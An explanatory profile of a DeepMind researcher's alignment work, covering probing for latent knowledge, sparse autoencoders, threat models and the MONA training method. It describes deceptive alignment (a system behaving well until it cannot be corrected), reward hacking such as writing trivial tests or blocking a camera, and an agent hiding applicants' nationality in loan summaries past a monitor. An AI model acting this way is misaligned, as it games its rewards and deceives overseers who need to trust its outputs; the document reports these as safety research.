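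The last test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions, with no added distractor. Chinchilla's probes were more accurate when the prompt began with instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths, whether or not the instructions were addressed to a "Professor Smith". The effect was less consistent in the other models. Such instructions should not matter if a probe reads the model's knowledge, and nobody has a principled way to choose the right prompt.

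Together these results are strong evidence that the methods find whatever is most prominent, but weaker evidence that the probes detect a character's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe in the first Alice test may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the label. Varma suggested to Filan that the probe might also have picked up what the model was about to write next.

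The consistency term seems to contribute little to CCS. CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, even though PCA has no consistency term. Scott Emmons had already calculated from the original CCS results that PCA was about 97–98% as effective as CCS.

### Can better tests rescue the idea?

In *Discussion*, a forum post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues said they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly with alignment strategies, and about 70% confident of the same for the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency. These figures came from a poll of five of the six authors, including Varma.

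They doubt the wider family of methods mainly because a model may also represent the beliefs of characters it simulates. A language model trained on the internet has to predict what all kinds of people will write, so it needs to represent what they believe. Varma's example was a factual question on which Republicans and Democrats disagree. While processing a text by a Republican, the model may represent both the true answer and the Republican one. Both answers flip when the statement is negated, so the CCS loss cannot distinguish them.

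Filan suggested adding more constraints, such as requiring that someone who believes A, and that A implies B, also believe B. A probe for "banana" and "shed" would presumably fail that test, but a simulated character can also be logical. Filan cited an especially difficult case from the team's writing, in which a good reasoner sometimes imagines the world where it is wrong about a claim and so represents a coherent set of beliefs with the opposite answer. Varma expected the problem to get worse as models become more powerful and simulate more such viewpoints.

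Burns had offered a different defense, that only a few features would pass the tests, so researchers could check them one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubted this because models can represent very many features, and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people all help predict text.

Varma was more hopeful about a less ambitious approach. He thought researchers could make real progress by combining consistency tests with labels wherever they know the truth, and collecting better labels each time a probe fails. He expected this to work "up to some point". A superhuman model might use concepts that have no short description in human language, and a simple probe might not be able to read those.

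Varma also saw some hope in how a model represents the truth, as opposed to how its beliefs relate to each other. A model might work out what is true before it works out what a character would say, so the truth would appear in earlier layers or take a shorter computation. Or it might store its own beliefs linearly and other people's in a more complicated form. He knew of no good candidate for such a difference, but in a 2024 talk on the paper he suggested using mechanistic interpretability to look for one.

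Later work has addressed the problem but not solved it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) acknowledges that, once normalization has removed the difference between the labels, the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. Anthropic's *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* (2026) tests prompting and probing on more realistic datasets and identifies three challenges: features more prominent than the truth, unbalanced training data, and questions to which the right response is uncertainty. Its two proposed remedies, one of which combines several predictors, helped only partly. Varma's objection has therefore held up against newer methods, though the study does not show that every such method must fail.

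### Sparse autoencoders

By April 2024, Varma was working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which also need no labels but break a model's activations into many features instead of looking for one particular thing. He told Filan that, besides the engineering challenge, they had the advantage of taking less human labor than earlier ways of studying circuits.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions. It gives each concept a direction in the space of activations, and the directions can overlap because only a few concepts are active at a time. An SAE tries to recover those directions. It rewrites an activation vector x as

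x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

where each d is a learned direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and M is much larger than the number of dimensions in x. Almost all the f values should be zero for any one input. The standard training loss was

loss = ‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The second term pushes features toward zero, but it also makes the active ones too small, which researchers call shrinkage. Suppose x has a single feature with a true strength of 1, and λ is 1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = ½, so the SAE's estimate is half the true strength.

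Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed it by splitting the calculation in two. A gate determines which features are active, and a second calculation estimates their strength. The two share most of their weights, so the SAE is nearly as small as before. The penalty applies only to the gate. It acts on the gate's input, because the on-off output provides no gradient for training. An extra loss term trains this input to be useful for reconstructing x as well.

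The team tested gated SAEs on models with up to 7 billion parameters. To measure fidelity, they replaced a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checked how much worse the model became at predicting text. Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active features as standard SAEs for comparable fidelity. They take up to 50% more computation to train, so the team gave the standard SAEs 50% more features to make the comparison fair. Correcting shrinkage explained only a small part of the gain, and the rest seems to have come from learning better directions. Human raters, who did not know which kind of SAE they were judging, scored 342 features and found the gated ones slightly more interpretable, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.06).

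A gated SAE with shared weights is equivalent to a simpler design, the JumpReLU SAE, which sets each feature to zero when it falls below its threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained this design directly in *Jumping Ahead*. They also penalized the number of active features instead of their strength, which removes the cause of shrinkage.

A tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing for a given input, so again there is no gradient. But it does change the average loss over many inputs, because a few of them lie very close to the threshold. The team showed how to estimate the gradient from those few. On the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, JumpReLU SAEs were more faithful than gated ones with the same number of active features. They were at least as good as TopK SAEs, which keep only the K strongest features. Raters found all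 three about equally interpretable. More JumpReLU features than gated ones were active on over 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words). These features tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the total. The team called the result "a mild improvement".

According to both papers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan developed the two methods. He and Arthur Conmy ran the main experiments on gated SAEs, and he trained the JumpReLU SAEs himself. Varma designed the code that trained the gated SAEs and wrote it with Tom Lieberum, and the JumpReLU paper credits them both with designing and building the training code. Conmy scaled the code up for the first paper, and Lieberum was instrumental in scaling it for the second. Neel Nanda provided leadership and advice on both.

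### Gemma Scope

Few researchers outside large companies could afford to train SAEs on every part of a modern model. In August 2024 DeepMind released a ready-made set, described in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). The set covers every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter one. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, which together have over 30 million features, though many probably overlap. There are more than 2,000 SAEs if versions with different numbers of active features are counted separately. Earlier work on modern models had usually covered a single layer, which is not enough to trace a computation from one layer to the next.

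Training the SAEs took over 20% of the computing power used for GPT-3. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (roughly 20 million gigabytes) to disk, because storing them was much cheaper than rerunning the models for each SAE. They also built shared servers so that several training runs could read the same data at once. Varma is sixth of the ten authors, but the author order does not show which parts he worked on.

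### The turn away from sparse autoencoders

In 2025 the team reported disappointing practical results with SAEs. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that differed from the training data. The probes, which were trained on labeled examples, worked very well and took little compute. The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Varma is not an author of the paper, but Rajamanoharan, Conmy, Lieberum and Nanda are.

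Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, again including Rajamanoharan and Nanda, reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). SAEs at first looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. A related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that faithful reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness. This matters for the gated and JumpReLU papers, whose main gains were in reconstruction. The JumpReLU paper had already cautioned that nobody knew how well its measures tracked practical value.

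The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed how much the harmful-intent test showed. Marks argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not beat a linear probe at this task, so the result counts more against interpretability in general than against SAEs. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for example to exclude irrelevant ones. A member of the team replied that the decision rested on more than one experiment. Several other applications had failed, SAEs missed some concepts, and their few successes seemed contrived.

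Marks has a point about the comparison. A linear probe has the advantage when people know what to look for and have labels for it, while the ELK problem is hardest when they have neither. But the team's broader experience is harder to dismiss, and SAEs have not yet solved that harder case. One participant in the exchange still valued SAEs for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behavior, but compared them to clustering methods and no longer expected them to find the "true" directions a model uses.

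DeepMind nevertheless kept releasing tools. On December 19, 2025, it announced *Gemma Scope 2*, a set for the newer Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. This time the set covered every layer of every model and focused more on versions tuned for chat. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the release also includes transcoders and crosscoders, related tools that help researchers follow a computation through the network, and repeats that fundamental SAE research is no longer a priority.

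## What does he think could go wrong with advanced AI, and which remedies has he worked on?

All of Varma's forum posts on the dangers of advanced AI have co-authors, so they show which views he was willing to put his name to, but not which parts he contributed. The 2024 interview is almost the only source for his own opinions.

### The team's account of the danger

In 2022 the DeepMind alignment team published several posts on threat models, which are accounts of how AI could come to cause a catastrophe. Four of them appear on Varma's forum profile. Vika (2022), in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, names him as one of eight authors of *Clarifying AI X-risk* and *Threat Model Literature Review*, and as one of four authors of each part of *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model*. (Vika is the forum name of Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher.)

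For *Clarifying AI X-risk*, the team reviewed existing threat models, sorted them by technical cause and by the path to catastrophe, and looked for one that everyone in the group found plausible. They concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest.

The argument begins with flawed training. Developers may reward the wrong behavior, or reward the right behavior and still get a system whose goal misgeneralizes. If the system is also good at planning, it can pursue the unintended goal in untested situations. Resources, influence and freedom from correction help with almost any goal, so the system has a reason to seek them. If it understands that it is being trained, it also has a reason to behave well until people can no longer change it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. The people in charge then see good behavior and don't intervene in time.

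Varma's experiments on goal misgeneralization support only the first part of this argument. The agent that followed a bad partner had the wrong goal, but it did not seek power or hide anything.

The "sharp left turn" is a more specific scenario, in which an AI system's capabilities increase rapidly. In August 2022, Vika, Varma and colleagues tried to make it concrete in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* by breaking it down into the claims that capabilities will generalize to many domains, that alignment techniques which used to work will fail during the transition, and that people won't be able to intervene. A co-author later called the scenario a special case of the team's consensus model, which does not require capabilities to arrive suddenly or all at once.

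The second part described the plan the team considered most promising for getting through such a transition. Developers would look for a model with beneficial goals beforehand and rely on it to preserve those goals as it became more capable. The model should have good goals before it understands its own situation, because otherwise it may become deceptive. Developers would therefore keep testing models during training and start again at any sign of bad goals or deception. Methods for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) could help by revealing whether a model believes it is in training and what goals it thinks it has.

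The team also explained how the plan could fail. Deceptive models may far outnumber well-meaning ones, and interpretability methods were still too crude to identify a complex goal. A model might also miss subtle changes in its own goals, or be unable to reflect on them until the transition had already begun.

A commenter on the second part thought this missed the main danger, which was that even if a model kept the same goals, pursuing them might no longer produce what people wanted as it became more capable. Krakovna replied that she counted this as part of preserving goals and agreed that it was a significant challenge. She also conceded that a lot depended on the model having beneficial goals to begin with, so the plan assumes that much of the original problem has already been solved.

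### His own views in 2024

In April 2024, Filan asked Varma whether interpretability and the science of deep learning might do harm by making AI more powerful. Varma said he felt "a lot of uncertainty". In one scenario he found plausible, developers would move toward human-level AI about as fast as they could. If there was danger, as he expected, he hoped monitoring and agreed red lines would let them coordinate a slowdown or even a pause near that level.

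The developers could then use these roughly human-level systems to make progress on alignment, partly to build a positive case that a system was safe instead of relying on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous. Varma did not know how long this would take. His story assumes that the developers could stop anyone outside the agreement from racing ahead, but he did not explain how.

In this scenario, he thought, safety research of this kind would probably not speed up AI much, because developers would reach human-level systems without it. He expected them to take up interpretability techniques themselves within a few years. Still, he was "pretty sympathetic" to the argument that safety-minded researchers should do such work in secret. Four months later he co-authored the public Gemma Scope release, so he evidently did not think all such work had to be secret.

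He preferred risky, neglected research partly because some problems take years of sequential work, and it may be too late to start once they become obvious. He gave ELK as his example. Researchers can already test how easily they can extract something like the truth from a model, but he also wanted them to think ahead about methods that would work on superintelligent systems.

When asked what follow-up work he would like to see, Varma called for test beds for ELK methods. These would be networks that are deceptive, or that are known to contain some piece of knowledge that does not show in their outputs. Researchers would then try everything they could to extract it, including probes, tests of the model's outputs and anomaly detection. Without good test beds, he said, "it's easy to fool yourself" about whether a method works, and his own experience with contrast-consistent search supports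 this.

### How MONA works

Varma's most direct work on a remedy is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, January 2025), which proposes a way to train agents that avoids some kinds of reward hacking even when nobody can detect them. Varma was the technical lead, coordinated the engineering and was responsible for one of the three test environments. Sebastian Farquhar led the team and wrote most of the paper. The idea owes much to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2014 proposed training agents on an overseer's approval.

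Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. This stops working when an agent's strategy is too complicated for people to follow. The paper therefore distinguishes single-step hacks from multi-step hacks, which work only when the agent combines two or more steps. Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because each step may look harmless, and an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

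Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such hacks because it gives an action credit for everything that follows. At each step *i*, it favors the action that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

Here, s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. If blocking a camera now makes a large reward possible ten steps later, training reinforces blocking the camera.

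MONA, or Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the later terms and adds a new one:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term, rᴵ, is the immediate reward. The second, rᴬ, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, another model or a hand-written rule. The evaluation can take as long as necessary, but the estimate must not depend on what happens after the action.

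The approval term keeps long-term plans possible. Without it, an agent would have no reason to do anything whose benefit comes later, such as writing careful tests for a program. The overseer can see why the tests will be useful, so the agent receives credit for them immediately. The agent can learn long plans only through steps whose value the overseer understands, but it may still outperform the overseer, since judging a plan is usually easier than coming up with it.

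Varma and his colleagues proved that, under MONA, an agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent does. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives for the current action, for example by making a bad action look good.

### Three tests

The team built three environments in which reward hacking was possible and easy to recognize. In each, they trained one agent with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA, using the same rewards for both.

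The first environment was a programming task for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model wrote test cases for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did better on the held-back tests. It also encountered the hacking strategy during training, but MONA gave the agent no incentive to adopt that strategy.

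To get this result, the team had to prompt Gemini to act as a "bad programmer", because it was already so good at programming that it had little room to improve. They believed that this subtly affected what the model learned.

Varma was responsible for the second environment, which involved loan applications. The same model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

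If a correct decision earns a reward of 1, a summary that secretly conveys nationality leads to a later reward of 1 and an honest one to 0.7, so ordinary training favors the secretive summary. Under MONA, only the monitor scores the summary, and it penalizes neither version, so the model gains nothing by hiding nationality in the text.

The results matched this reasoning. Both agents learned to avoid the monitor's penalties almost completely. The ordinary agent still made nearly perfect decisions, but its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change did not affect its performance.

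The ordinary agent had learned to pass on nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio when the teacher was Welsh, but wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income" when the teacher was English.

It is less clear why the model hid the information. The team once reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still concealed it. This suggests that it was not simply evading the monitor. A follow-up post three months later, also on Varma's profile, reported the same concealment without any pressure from a monitor. The researchers suspected that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to mention nationality. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce hidden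 signals, but it is weak evidence that monitoring causes them.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a simple grid in which an agent pushed two boxes into a hole. Each box earned 1 point and each move subtracted 0.01. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to deliver only one, but it could block the camera with a box and then deliver both. Agents that planned one step ahead and received accurate approval did the task as intended. Agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents needed a longer planning horizon to do the task well, but even with very noisy approval, some horizons gave good results without hacking.

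### Costs and objections

MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training because it is not designed to maximize total reward. It also rules out some good strategies along with the bad ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved that move. Farquhar and colleagues accepted these drawbacks for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, but did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

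The method does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The team argued that such tricks are easier to detect if developers keep each step small enough to evaluate. For a strongly superhuman system, the steps might have to be very small.

A more basic objection is that removing an incentive does not guarantee good behavior. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that an agent trained on short-term rewards might still learn to plan for itself. Goal misgeneralization makes the problem worse, since the agent's goals need not match its rewards. The MONA team acknowledged this possibility and claimed only that their training would not encourage such plans.

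MONA's safety also depends on how the overseer arrives at its approval. In the loan task, the team tried one of the most convenient ways to automate approval. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, then scored the summary by checking the result. Reward hacking returned because the agent learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues described a range of alternatives, from an overseer's own predictions to full knowledge of the outcome, which would turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. They expected safety to decline along this range and left others to measure how fast.

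In results DeepMind released for a neural-network version of the Camera Dropbox task, the ordinary agent hacked its reward in 91.5% of cases. The MONA agent never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) made a start by replacing the perfect approval with a learned one. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behavior, another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second.

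The best agent trained this way never hacked its reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributed the low success rate to too little training. The agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat at it either, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

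It is also not known how well MONA works on ordinary tasks. The team tried more realistic settings at the start of the project but found it very hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. By the time the paper came out, the team's core members had moved on to other projects.

### The 2025 safety plan

Varma was also a core contributor to a much broader paper in April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how DeepMind might prevent AI from causing severe harm to humanity. The core contributors are listed alphabetically, so his place in the list does not show what he wrote.

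The plan covers misuse by people and misalignment, which it defines as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. "Knowingly" here also covers a system that has learned an instinctive bias, or one that training has led to believe a harmful action is good. The plan does not cover honest mistakes by AI systems or harms that arise from the interaction of many people and systems.

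Shah and colleagues proposed two lines of defense against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge outputs they could not judge alone. In case this fails, developers also treat the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring what it does and limiting what it can access. The researchers warn that using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal could teach a system to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it, which is also a concern in the MONA paper.

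Varma and his coauthors thought it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they favored methods that developers could add quickly to existing training. They also assumed that capabilities would not jump suddenly relative to the computing power and research effort behind them, which would give developers a chance to test each method as systems improved. Progress would then be more gradual than in the "sharp left turn", a scenario Varma helped analyze in 2022.

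Like Varma in 2024, they expected that AI might take over some of the safety research. But they left the new risks of superintelligence for later, whereas he had told Filan that researchers needed to work on methods for superintelligent systems well in advance.
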